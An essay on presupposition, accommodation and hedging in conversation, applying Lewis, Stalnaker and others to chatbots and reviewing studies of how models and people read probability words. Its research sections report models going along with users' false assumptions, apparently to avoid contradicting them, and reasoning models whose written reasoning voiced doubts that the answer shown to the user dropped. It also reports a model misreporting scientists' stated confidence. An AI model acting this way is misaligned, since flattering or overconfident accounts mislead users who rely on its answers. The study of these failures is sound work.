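Lewis applies the same scheme to modal verbs such as "can", "must" and "might". People using them consider some possibilities and ignore others, and the boundary between the two is part of the score. In his example, Lewis is talking with an elected official who faces an embarrassment, and both are ignoring any option that would be political suicide. The official says that he must either destroy the evidence or claim to have been fighting Communism, and asks what else he can do. Lewis rudely replies that he can put the public interest first for once. The reply would be false if they kept ignoring that option, so the boundary moves outward to include it, which makes the reply true. If the official then protests, "I can't do that," he is wrong because the boundary has already moved.

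A skeptic can use the same move against someone who looks at a cat in a carton and says, "I just can't be wrong about that!" The skeptic answers that a demon might be deceiving the speaker, who then has to concede. But Lewis holds that the claim was true when the speaker made it, because demons weren't then among the relevant possibilities.

The boundary does not move back inward as easily, and Lewis says he doesn't know why. He notices a similar asymmetry in standards of precision. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for many conversations, but once somebody has insisted on the details of the coastline, going back to the looser standard is awkward. Part of the explanation may be that mentioning a possibility is enough to bring it into consideration, and asking someone to ignore it means mentioning it again.

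This matters when an assistant answers with a long list, such as "It might be the battery, the charger, a clogged fan, a failing motherboard, bad memory or malware." Every item could be true as a "might" claim even if malware caused only one in a thousand such shutdowns, so the assistant hardly risks being wrong. Before reading the list, a user who was considering only the battery and the charger could have tested the charger, found that it worked, and truthfully concluded, "Then it must be the battery." After reading it, they can't say this until they have also ruled out the fan, the motherboard, the memory and malware.

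If the assistant then says, "You can ignore malware," the user may reasonably want to know why it came up. A clean virus scan would settle the question better. The assistant can also use probability words, as in "It's most likely the battery, and malware very rarely does this," to tell the user where to start while leaving malware among the possibilities.

Lewis's rule concerns which possibilities count as relevant, not how probable people will think they are. A user can treat malware as relevant and still give it a credence of 0.001. Lewis also warns against assuming that the wider view is truer merely because it is hard to reverse. But people sometimes need the wider view, as the official's case shows. A user whose fan is clogged will be glad the assistant mentioned it.

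### Objecting, and why people usually don't

A listener can refuse to accommodate. In *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, the philosopher Stephen Yablo describes a test for presuppositions based on such refusals. If a sentence presupposes something the listener didn't know, the listener can sensibly reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that."

A user who replies "No, it doesn't cover mine" rejects the coverage but still treats the recall as real, because presuppositions survive negation. To challenge the recall itself, the user has to interrupt the conversation and ask, "Wait, what recall?" The assistant can then repair the common ground by naming the recall or admitting that it doesn't know of one.

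von Fintel (2006), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, gives two reasons why listeners tend not to object. They may have no view of their own and trust the speaker to know. Or they may not care enough about the point to disrupt the conversation. A user who trusts the assistant comes to believe that there is a recall, while one who plans to buy a new battery anyway may accept the recall without believing in it.

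Critics have complained that accommodation seems like magic and that theorists rely on it suspiciously often. They suggest that if speakers can so freely presuppose things their listeners don't know, presuppositions may not have to be common ground at all. Von Fintel replies that a presupposition has to be common ground by the time listeners add the speaker's main point, not before she speaks. In an example from Stalnaker, Phoebe leaves a meeting, telling people who know nothing about her pets that she has to collect her cat from the vet. Her listeners can see that she expects them to accept that she has a cat, and they can do so before they add that she has to collect it.

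Roberts thinks this debate conflates two kinds of case. When listeners hear "my cat", they have all the information they need and only have to accept it. Other expressions leave a gap that listeners must repair. If someone says out of the blue, "Tonight, John is having dinner in New York, too," the word "too" requires some other relevant diner, and listeners can't work out who that is. "The recall" seems to fall between the two. The user learns that there is a recall but not who issued it or what for, and will naturally assume that the manufacturer recalled this type of battery. The user may therefore form a more detailed false belief than the assistant expressed.

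Roberts, following Thomason, describes accommodation as removing obstacles to the speaker's plan. The listener works out what the speaker is trying to do, notices what would have to be true for it to succeed, and cooperates if the result is consistent and coherent. For example, a user who knows that the manufacturer has never recalled anything can't add a recall to the common ground without contradiction.

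In *How is presupposition accommodation constrained, again?*, Benbaji-Elhadad and Doron argue that accommodation is as automatic as accepting an ordinary assertion. The main evidence against them is that listeners seem to resist accommodating surprising presuppositions, as in "Sorry I'm late, I was parking my camel." But they observe that "I was parking my vehicle. It's a camel" is just as odd, even though it asserts the camel rather than presupposing it. They conclude that the speaker's mistake is giving the information in the wrong order, since listeners would want to hear about the camel first. Their account depends on some questions being more urgent than others, but they leave "urgent" largely undefined.

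Their theory also explains why a presupposition makes a poor answer to a direct question. If someone asks whether Mary has any siblings, "She is meeting her sister" is a strange reply. Accommodating the assumption that Mary has a sister already settles the question, so the rest of the sentence adds nothing to the answer. Likewise, a user who asks "Has there been a recall?" would find "The recall might cover it" odd, and would probably notice that the assistant had skipped a step. A user who asked only why the laptop shuts down would be much less likely to notice.

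### Experiments on presupposed misinformation

If people examine presupposed claims less closely than asserted ones, an assistant that is wrong about a recall existing is more likely to mislead them with "The recall might cover it" than with "There is a recall." *The "exaptation" of linguistic implicit strategies* argues that people do examine presupposed claims less closely, and cites the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" The question presupposes that Moses took the animals, and almost all of them answered "two" without noticing that it should have been Noah. This result doesn't by itself show that presupposition was responsible, because the two names are also easy to confuse.

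Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, tested whether a false presupposition can affect what people later report having seen. In one experiment, 150 students watched a video of a car accident. The video showed no barn, but half of the students were then asked how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road". The other half were asked the same question without the mention of a barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second.

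Perhaps mentioning a barn was enough, even if the question didn't assume there was one. Loftus tested this with another 150 students, who watched a film in which a car hits a baby carriage. She divided them into three groups and questioned them about five things that weren't in the film, such as a school bus. A week later, she asked all of them directly about the five things, and the last column shows how often each group said "yes".

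| Group | Example of a question straight after the film | "Yes" a week later |
|---|---|---|
| False presupposition | "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" | 29.2% |
| Direct question | "Did you see a school bus in the film?" | 15.6% |
| Control | No question about the bus | 8.4% |

The presupposition group differed significantly from both other groups, while the direct-question group did not differ significantly from the control group. So presupposing the bus had an effect beyond mentioning it. Still, about 70% of the presupposition group's answers were correct. Loftus's results show that people can absorb a presupposed falsehood, but not that they would have been more careful with an asserted one, because no group read the plain statement "There was a school bus."

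Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory*, suspected that the effect depended on where the questions seemed to come from, since questions in a laboratory have no obvious author with an interest in the answer. They showed 106 students slides of a staged collision and then asked about it. Some versions of the questions presupposed four things that weren't in the slides, including bushes on a corner. Two days later, students who had read these questions with no stated source reported seeing an average of 0.94 of the four things. The average was only 0.54 among students who were told that the lawyer for one of the drivers had written the questions, close to the 0.43 of a control group whose questions didn't presuppose these things.

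A second experiment, with 111 high school students, put three false presuppositions into an eyewitness account. Students who thought the account came from a bystander reported an average of 1.11 of the three false details, compared with 0.78 for those who thought it came from the driver who caused the crash and 0.58 for the control group. Dodd and Bradshaw conclude that people don't accept presuppositions automatically. The driver's account did not differ significantly from the control, but each group had fewer than forty students, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Benbaji-Elhadad and Doron could also reply that people discount a biased driver's assertions too, so distrust of the source doesn't distinguish presuppositions from assertions.

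The lawyer and the driver both had a motive to mislead. Dodd and Bradshaw did not test an honest source that is often mistaken, which is closer to an assistant that mentions a recall that never happened.

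## Whether a chatbot can share common ground with a user

Stalnaker and Lewis were describing conversation between people. When an assistant writes, "It's probably the battery," and the user answers, "OK," the user has accepted something. It is less clear that the assistant has accepted anything, or even that it made a claim for the user to accept.

### Do chatbots assert anything?

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, see a reasonable case that chatbots make assertions. Developers train chatbots to be informative, so the purpose of their output is arguably to inform people, as it is with human assertions. People also treat a chatbot's factual answers differently from its fiction, and complain of "hallucination" only when a factual answer is false. Chatbots also behave much like people who have asserted something. If an assistant says a device's battery may be faulty, it gives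 reasons when asked, and it usually withdraws the diagnosis if the user shows that the battery is healthy.

Many philosophers argue that chatbots lack the states of mind needed to assert anything. If ants happened to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they wouldn't be asserting it, because they wouldn't understand the words or intend to say anything. Some theories require more. Paul Grice held that a speaker must intend the listener to form a belief, and to form it partly because the listener recognizes this intention. On Stalnaker's theory, the speaker must keep track of the common ground.

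Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models reason about speakers in this way. They used sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," which can be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. The twelve models, eleven of them open-weight, mostly recognized that such sentences are odd, and were far more likely to accept one when the speaker was only reading its first half aloud from a worksheet. But the models' answers about what they would say in various situations were inconsistent with their separate answers about what situation a speaker might be in. Their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about the paradox instead of working out what the speaker believed. People may not always do better, since Williams and Bayne point out that human conversation often relies on crude shortcuts too.

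Another objection is that chatbots aren't answerable for what they say. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose argument Williams and Bayne discuss, hold that only something open to sanction can assert. Listeners must track its credibility, it must be sensitive to that tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for it. They grant that chatbots meet the first condition, and that some may meet the second because human ratings shape their training. But nothing seems to be bad for a chatbot, as the third condition requires. A thermometer that recalibrated itself after enough complaints would also meet the first two conditions, but it is implausible that a thermometer asserts the temperature.

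Some philosophers look for a compromise. Philip Nickel compares a talking machine to a girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She makes the request, but he is responsible for it. Williams and Bayne object that nobody fills the father's role in an ordinary chatbot conversation, since no employee decided to tell this user that the battery was at fault. Fintan Mallory suggests that users are engaged in make-believe, which Williams and Bayne reject because it treats chatbots as equivalent to calculators. They prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters", which have some of what assertion requires, but imperfectly, like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day.

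A defender of chatbots could also stop calling their output "assertion" without losing much. Passengers learn their gate from an airport loudspeaker in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses the term "quasi-assertion" for output that informs people like this without the beliefs and intentions behind ordinary assertion. But Almotahari argues that quasi-assertion can't inform people in quite the same way as assertion. On this view, cooperative speakers show respect by taking their listener's goals into account, and anyone who benefits from such respect owes it in return. We owe chatbots no such respect, so they can't be cooperating with us and may be more like reliable clocks.

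The argument won't persuade anyone who thinks a machine could cooperate without being owed anything. Even if the argument is sound, people can still form good beliefs from a machine, as they do when they read a clock. So a user's beliefs may change in much the same way whichever side is right, but the value of a chatbot's hedges does depend on the answer.

### A hedge that nobody stands behind

If a friend tells you that the bank is open on Sunday and it isn't, the friend owes you an apology or an excuse. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots create the same expectation, but nobody is there to meet it. If a chatbot says that a film starts at eight and the user complains that it didn't, the chatbot may reply "I apologize!", but it is unclear who is accountable for the mistake. Löhr thinks that users can't make sense of these conversations without holding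 the chatbot itself responsible. We must either broaden our idea of responsibility, which Löhr favors, or conclude that chatbots don't really speak.

If a hedge reduces the speaker's responsibility for a claim, as Benton and van Elswyk hold, it can't do so when nobody is responsible for the claim. The user also loses a reason to take the hedge seriously, because an assistant has no customers of its own to lose. A repair technician who keeps saying "definitely" and being wrong will lose customers, so the technician's choice of "probably" shows roughly what they are prepared to answer for.

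If the hedge is well calibrated, users can still rely on it as they would on a gauge, though they rarely see the record that would show this. A company could take responsibility for its assistant's answers, perhaps by refunding anyone who replaces a healthy battery on the assistant's advice, but that would also give the company a reason to make the assistant hedge everything.

### Conversational alignment

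How well chatbots handle a conversation can be considered separately from what they are. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) consider it in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*. They call an assistant conversationally aligned if it handles context and common ground as human communicative practice requires. Their eleven criteria include keeping track of what "it" and "there" refer to, updating the common ground as the conversation goes on, and keeping one conversation's common ground separate from another's. The assistant should also notice when the parties are working from different assumptions and ask about the difference, and users should be able to find out what it is taking for granted.

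Sterken and Kirkpatrick doubt that language models can fully meet these criteria, partly because of how models handle earlier messages. A model processes the conversation as one long string of text, up to a limit. If a user mentions early on that they replaced the battery last week, the assistant may again suggest the battery is at fault once that message falls outside the limit. A summary of the earlier messages might also omit the replacement. Raising the limit or adding a separate memory preserves more, but the assistant may then mix up information that should stay separate, such as by answering a billing question with advice about a software bug. Sterken and Kirkpatrick call this "context collapse", a term from research on social media, where a post meant for friends also reaches colleagues and family.

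Sterken and Kirkpatrick also argue that a user typically has to do the work of setting out the context alone, whereas two people build it up together, each adjusting to the other. The user might type "Assume you are a historian" and name the audience and the tone. The prompt is then both a remark and a description of the context for understanding it. They suggest that assistants should confirm what they have understood, and that users should be able to ask, "What do you think my goal is here?"

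Some of this is out of date. They discuss models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and their claim that users can't get a model to be sarcastic without circumventing its safeguards was too strong. Deciding which earlier details matter is still difficult when a model can take in more text. But they argue from invented examples, which can't show how often these failures happen.

### How often models check

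In psychology and linguistics, "grounding" is the work people do together to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purposes. To do this, a technician might ask a clarifying question ("Do you mean that it turns off, or that it goes to sleep?"), ask a follow-up ("Does it happen when it's plugged in?") or say, "I see."

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted these three grounding acts in conversations between people involving emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. They then had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, given the conversation up to that point. The model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. In the emotional-support conversations, 28% of the human supporters' messages were follow-up questions,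 compared with 11% of the model's, and the model produced no clarifying questions. A prompt written to encourage grounding raised the model's follow-up questions to 42% of its messages, above the human rate, but they still often came in different places from the human ones. GPT-3.5 has long been superseded, so these results are historical.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat to conversations in which a person played the assistant. Users of the models asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns and the models did so in 2%, which is the basis for saying that models clarify a third as often as people. But the human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the models' rate may be normal for the role. The models differed more clearly from the human assistants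 in how much they wrote, giving more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5%. Users corrected misunderstandings in 18% of their turns with the models and 3% with the human assistants, although the tasks also differed.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) reviews studies in which models rarely started a repair and asked for clarification at different points than people did. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that users who answer an assistant's clarifying questions will feel better understood and so check its answer less. That would be a drawback of better grounding, because an assistant can understand a question exactly and still answer it incorrectly.

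### When the user's assumption is false

A user may ask, "Does the recall cover my model?" when there has been no recall. The user has introduced a false presupposition, and the assistant can object to it or accommodate it.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested this with the positions of German political parties. A direct question asked whether a party supported some policy. A loaded question took the wrong position for granted, for instance by asking whether voters had discovered that the Christian Democrats wanted to replace the euro, which they didn't. Annotators sorted the answers to 882 loaded questions, each asked three times:

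| Model | Accepted the false assumption | Unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

Ignorance explains only some of the failures to reject false assumptions. Even when GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false assumption all three times for only 53% of the loaded questions. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models imitate the way people avoid contradicting someone to spare them embarrassment. GPT-4o was right on 89.5% of direct questions when the correct answer was yes, but on only 63.6% when it was no. That fits their explanation, though a simple bias towards "yes" would produce the same numbers.

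Models that reason in writing before they answer do somewhat better. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models available in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 13,000 claims. They asked about each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim was true. With reasoning switched on, the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the prompt demanded an article. Someone who demands a persuasive article isn't quite asking whether the claim is true, so some of these failures may come more from following instructions than from error.

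Reasoning also made the models more decisive. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which two of the models supported false claims, and found that the written reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them. In most of those cases, small errors then built up into a confident answer, and the part addressed to the user left out the doubts.

An assistant that hedged in line with its confidence still wouldn't reliably flag false presuppositions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) examines 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rest on a false presupposition. Across five models, measures of confidence in the answer barely distinguished the two halves, scoring between 0.50 and 0.58 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. A model can be as confident about what a nonexistent product recall covers as about a real one, so the assistant has to check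 separately whether the recall exists. Asking models whether a question was sound helped only a little, because they mostly answered that it was.

### What users challenge

Users can check whether a chatbot shares common ground with them. In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot* (Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin, 2025), 32 Hungarian university students talked in English with Meta's BlenderBot on three consecutive days. The students treated earlier conversations as shared history. On the second day, nine of them opened by referring to the first, with greetings such as "Hi Blender, remember me?" The conversations also grew longer, from an average of 30 turns on the first day to 39 on the third.

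BlenderBot often failed to do its part in building common ground. When one student recalled that it had said it disliked snakes, it replied that it loved them and kept several. The student reminded it of other things it had said, got further contradictions, and left. Dombi and colleagues interpret such exits as a refusal to go on building common ground alone. The exchanges they quote support this, but 68 of the 96 conversations ended without a goodbye, so an abrupt ending isn't much evidence by itself. BlenderBot is also an old system whose contradictions were easy to spot. A fluent assistant's mistakes about what was said earlier are harder for users to notice.

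In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users of more capable assistants respond to answers, using 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, the latest from October 2025. If the assistant says "It's probably the battery," the reply "Are you sure?" counts as checking, "No, I replaced it last week" as challenging, and "How do I replace it?" as accepting. When the answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, users checked or challenged it 28.7% of the time.

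Relative to accepting an answer, users were about 10% more likely to check it and about 4% more likely to challenge it when it expressed uncertainty. In technical help, they were 8% more likely to check and 14% less likely to challenge. So a user with a broken laptop may tend to take "probably" as an invitation to ask more. But assistants presumably hedge more on hard questions, which users might have queried anyway, so the logs can't show whether the hedging itself made users query more.

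Answers that hedge by attributing a claim to someone else, such as a support forum, are a particular worry because they shift responsibility for the claim to a source that the user often can't inspect directly. Biswas and Lin found language invoking research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers they examined, but a web address in only 1.33%. Their detector often flagged such language wrongly, and the logs may have lost some links, but a large gap remains after allowing for the detector's errors.

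Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had checked or challenged the previous one, but most of that difference arose because some conversations contained much more questioning throughout. Differences between conversations also make it harder to interpret Shaikh and colleagues' finding that a misunderstanding was more likely after an earlier one. The first may have caused the second, or the conversation may have been difficult from the start.

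The other 71.3% of replies show only that users continued without visibly objecting. Some may have tested the battery or searched for the recall before replying. The logs also exclude anyone who read the answer and never replied, including any who immediately bought a battery.

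## What probability words mean to people and to models

On most semantic theories, "It's probably the battery" commits the speaker and listener only to a chance above one half. People who say or hear it usually have something more definite in mind, but it varies from person to person.

In 1951, CIA analyst Sherman Kent's office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant about a 65% chance, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. He later proposed a scale that assigned each phrase a range of probabilities. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12.

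### Putting numbers on words

Kent prescribed meanings, whereas psychologists have mostly tried to measure the ones people already use. Some ask for a percentage, some report a range of answers, and some use a seven-point rating scale. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, merged several such studies into a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings behind each. They took the midpoint of each range and stretched the seven-point scale to run from 0 to 1. Some of their values, as percentages, are:

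| Expression | Average | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 782 |
| Very likely | 85% | 1,079 |
| Probable | 68% | 2,311 |
| Likely | 66% | 2,227 |
| May | 50% | 27 |
| Possible | 46% | 2,663 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 1,752 |

The table has no entry for "probably" or "might"; the closest entries are "probable" and "may". Based on those, a typical reader of "It's probably the battery. The recall might cover it" would give the battery about two chances in three and the recall about one in two. The recall figure is weak evidence because it rests on 27 ratings and people may choose a number near 50% to show that they can't tell. "Don't know" averages 43% in the table, close to the 45% for "maybe".

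Merging studies also produces odd results. "Absolutely certain" averages 92%, the same as "almost certain" and lower than plain "certain", at 96%. Presumably nobody uses the words that way, and the values differ because different people answered different questions. A 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, one of the table's sources, found 35 expressions whose average values form an orderly progression, but results varied considerably between studies.

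### Why an average misleads

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses an older benchmark by Mosteller and Youtz, who combined 20 studies. In that benchmark, "possible" averages about 37%, nine percentage points lower than in Duan and colleagues' table. But respondents had split into two groups, one putting "possible" near zero and the other near 50%, so the average doesn't reflect how either group used the word.

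Readers also differ on what "likely" means. In one of the studies behind the 115-entry table, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%, so about a quarter of readers took the word to mean 55% or less, and about another quarter took it to mean at least 85%.

Each reader also takes an expression to mean a range of probabilities. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest chance of being right that an AI's wording conveyed. The English speakers' ranges were 23 points wide on average. Across all the languages, the annotators' ranges for about one expression in nine left a gap in the middle. Often the gap separated one person from everyone else, but for "There's a chance this is correct," it separated at least two English speakers from the rest.

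The real disagreement may be greater than reported, because Terranova and colleagues excluded six of their 70 annotators for failing attention checks. Annotators failed if they gave a high-certainty phrase a minimum below 40% or a low-certainty phrase a maximum above 60%. Some of the six may have been careless, but others may have read the phrases carefully and understood them differently.

People's readings of a probability word also depend on how common the event is, how severe it would be and what they think of the speaker, according to earlier findings cited in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024). If an assistant says it's possible that a swollen battery will catch fire, a user may take this to mean a low probability because battery fires are rare, or a high one because a fire would be serious. Since serious events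 are often rare, researchers can't easily separate the effect of severity from that of rarity.

The grammatical subject of a sentence can also change how people understand it. According to research that Belem and colleagues cite, people take "I am almost certain" to be mainly about gaps in the speaker's knowledge, and "It is almost certain" to be mainly about chance in the world. An assistant that hasn't seen the laptop has a gap in its knowledge, since the battery is already either faulty or not.

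A listener's own opinion can also interfere, though perhaps less than expected. Belem and colleagues gave 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. Participants couldn't know about the pets, but other sentences contained trivia that they could often recognize as true or false. The chance that someone's answer matched that of a randomly chosen person from the pets group was 17.6% for the unknowable claims and 16.7% for the trivia. So people can report a speaker's confidence without mixing in much of their own.

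### "A chance" and "not certain"

Two phrases can have nearly the same average and still suggest opposite conclusions. In Duan and colleagues' table, "chance" averages 42% and "not certain" averages 40%. If a user asks whether a new battery will fix their laptop, "There's a chance it will" draws attention to the repair working and gives them a reason to try it, while "It's not certain that it will" draws attention to the repair failing and gives them a reason not to buy one. Psychologists call this property directionality.

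One way to find a phrase's direction is to add a reason. "There's a chance a new battery will fix it, because the old one is swollen" sounds natural. "It's not certain that a new battery will fix it, because the old one is swollen" sounds confused, since a swollen battery is a reason to expect the repair to work. The second sentence would make sense with a reason for doubt, such as "because the charger is faulty too".

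A battery retailer's assistant could therefore say "there's a chance" a new battery will help and "it's not certain" a new charger will, even if each were 40% likely to work. Someone checking only the probabilities would find no error in either statement.

People also translate negative expressions into numbers less precisely than positive ones, according to research by Smithson and others that Petridis and colleagues report. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their averages would add up to 100%, but in the older benchmark they add up to 85%. "Probable" and "improbable" add up to 84%. In Duan and colleagues' table, "likely" is about 16 points above even odds and "unlikely" is 30 points below. So to an average reader, an assistant that says "It's unlikely to be the charger" makes a stronger claim than one that says "It's likely to be the charger".

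### How models interpret the same words

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked several models for 15 estimates each of 17 probability expressions and compared them with the answers of 123 people in an earlier survey. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. The study later appeared in *npj Complexity*. Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, a summary from the researchers' university, gives the final count as 13 of 17.

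GPT-4's median estimate matched the human median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". It differed by 10 percentage points for "probable" and "unlikely", and by 15 for "likely" (roughly two-thirds for people and about four-fifths for GPT-4). GPT-3.5, though the weaker model, was usually closer to the human medians. These comparisons are a little uneven because the models saw the expressions in short narratives, while the human figures came from a separate survey.

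Tang and colleagues also tried narratives about a man or a woman. Which one they used made almost no difference, but mentioning either made the answers less varied. For some expressions, including "highly likely" and "improbable", the GPT models' estimates were all the same number. According to Ballon, the researchers' explanation is that sentences about "he" or "she" may be more formulaic in the training data. The gendered tests used only ten estimates per expression, so they could have missed modest differences between the estimates for men and women.

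In a further test, GPT-4 had to choose the probability phrase itself. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of which were below 99, and asked whether another specimen's height was "almost certainly", "likely to be", "maybe", "unlikely to be" or "almost certainly not" below 99. GPT-4 did better than chance on such questions but was far from consistent. When the probability varied in steps across questions, it often kept choosing the same phrase.

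Belem and colleagues tested ten models on the same sentences they had given to people. Seven of the models matched the group's answers more closely than a typical person did, partly because the models kept giving popular answers while people's answers varied more. A model can therefore match the group well without predicting how a particular user will read a probability word.

The models were supposed to report how sure the speaker was, but they did worse when they had their own estimate of whether the claim was true, because that estimate affected their answers. On the trivia sentences, their agreement with the human answers fell by 4.3 points on average, compared with 0.9 for people. The six best models rated the same hedge 7 points higher, on average, when the statement was true than when it was false. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points.

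In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two imaginary studies, in each of which scientists thought a claim "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but that the study "suggests" a "possible link" when the claim was that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. The weaker headline might do less harm, but it still misreports how confident the scientists were. It would have been better to report their confidence accurately and add that the claim is false.

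The same could happen when a model summarizes a technician's note that says "It's probably the charger". A model that rates the battery as the more likely cause might write that the technician "suggests" it could be the charger, and the user couldn't tell whether the doubt was the technician's or the model's. The models in this study are old, and newer ones may do better.

Petridis and colleagues tested 19 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on eleven probability expressions without any surrounding claim. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others higher numbers than people do. The gap was largest for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The upward shift seemed about two points larger for negative words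 such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The human benchmark is decades old, so people's usage may have changed.

Petridis and colleagues worry that if a model calls side effects "unlikely" and attaches a higher probability to the word than the patient does, the patient will underestimate the risk. This assumes that models choose words in line with how they interpret them. To check, the researchers gave each model a number and asked for a matching word, then gave the word back in a separate query and asked for a number. On average, the second number differed from the first by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 nano was off by 27 points, slightly worse than if it had answered "50" every time. So the assumption is reasonable for the larger models, at least when they start from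 a stated number. An assistant answering a user's question has to choose a word without being given a number, and this test doesn't measure whether that word matches the assistant's accuracy.

Duan and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's values for probability words from how often its answers were correct when it used them. They list its "very likely" at 36%, against 85% for people, and its "likely" at zero. The zero doesn't show that GPT-4o understands "likely" to mean "impossible".

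### Hedges in other languages

Translation adds another source of error. When Tang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese prompts, GPT-4's median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points and its median for "we doubt" by 40. GPT-3.5's median for "we doubt" moved by 65. Most other expressions moved much less. The wording may explain the largest shifts, since the common Chinese verb *huáiyí* can mean either "doubt" or "suspect", and "We suspect it's the battery" is nearly the opposite of "We doubt it's the battery". Belem and colleagues add that phrases such as "very likely" may mean something different to Chinese speakers, in which case a model could be right to change its estimate with the language.

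Terranova and colleagues had native speakers of English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese judge answers that GPT-5 mini had written to multiple-choice questions at four levels of confidence. Between seven and ten speakers judged 80 answers in each language, 560 in all. Judgments differed most between languages at the lowest and highest levels of confidence. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher numbers to the least confident answers than most other groups, while Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to the most confident ones. At the moderate level, only two of the 21 pairs of languages differed significantly.

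Japanese speakers also disagreed most among themselves. For a quarter of the expressions, their ranges did not form one continuous range, compared with 14% in English and about 1% in Chinese. One such expression translates as "I can't assert it, but it may be a." Some annotators took the double hedge to mean almost no confidence, and others low to moderate confidence.

These results suggest that an assistant can't keep its stated confidence constant by translating its hedges word for word. But it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the readers, because the answers in the seven languages weren't translations of one another. GPT-5 mini may have written weaker "high confidence" answers in Japanese than in German. The groups were also small, and all six excluded annotators came from the Japanese, Chinese and Hindi groups, which could have hidden some differences or exaggerated others.

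### Words, numbers or both

An assistant could avoid many of these problems by writing "There's a 65% chance that it's the battery." The user then doesn't have to guess what "probably" means. But 65% looks more exact than most diagnoses can justify, and some people find percentages hard to interpret. People generally prefer words when expressing their own uncertainty, so a conversation full of percentages may seem unnatural. The percentage can also be wrong. When Terranova and colleagues compared ways of obtaining a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions, asking for a percentage gave the worst calibration.

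Combining words and numbers seems better, as in "It's probably the battery (roughly 60–70%)." The range limits how differently readers can interpret "probably," without implying an exact figure. Adding a number doesn't remove directionality, since "There's a chance it will work (about 40%)" is still more encouraging than "It's not certain to work (about 40%)." An assistant can counter this by stating both probabilities: "There's about a 40% chance that a new battery will fix it, and a 60% chance that it won't."

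Mayank Kejriwal, one of Tang's coauthors, recommends putting numerical ranges next to probability words and suggests that assistants ask users what they mean by a vague word. In an example Ballon invented, a doctor writes that serious side effects from a vaccine are "unlikely", meaning 1% or 2%. An AI system rewrites this as a warning about "a meaningful risk", and a patient who reads it considers skipping the vaccine. The assistant could have asked the doctor for a figure before rewriting. Asking every time would be tiresome, but it is worthwhile when a misreading could affect someone's treatment.

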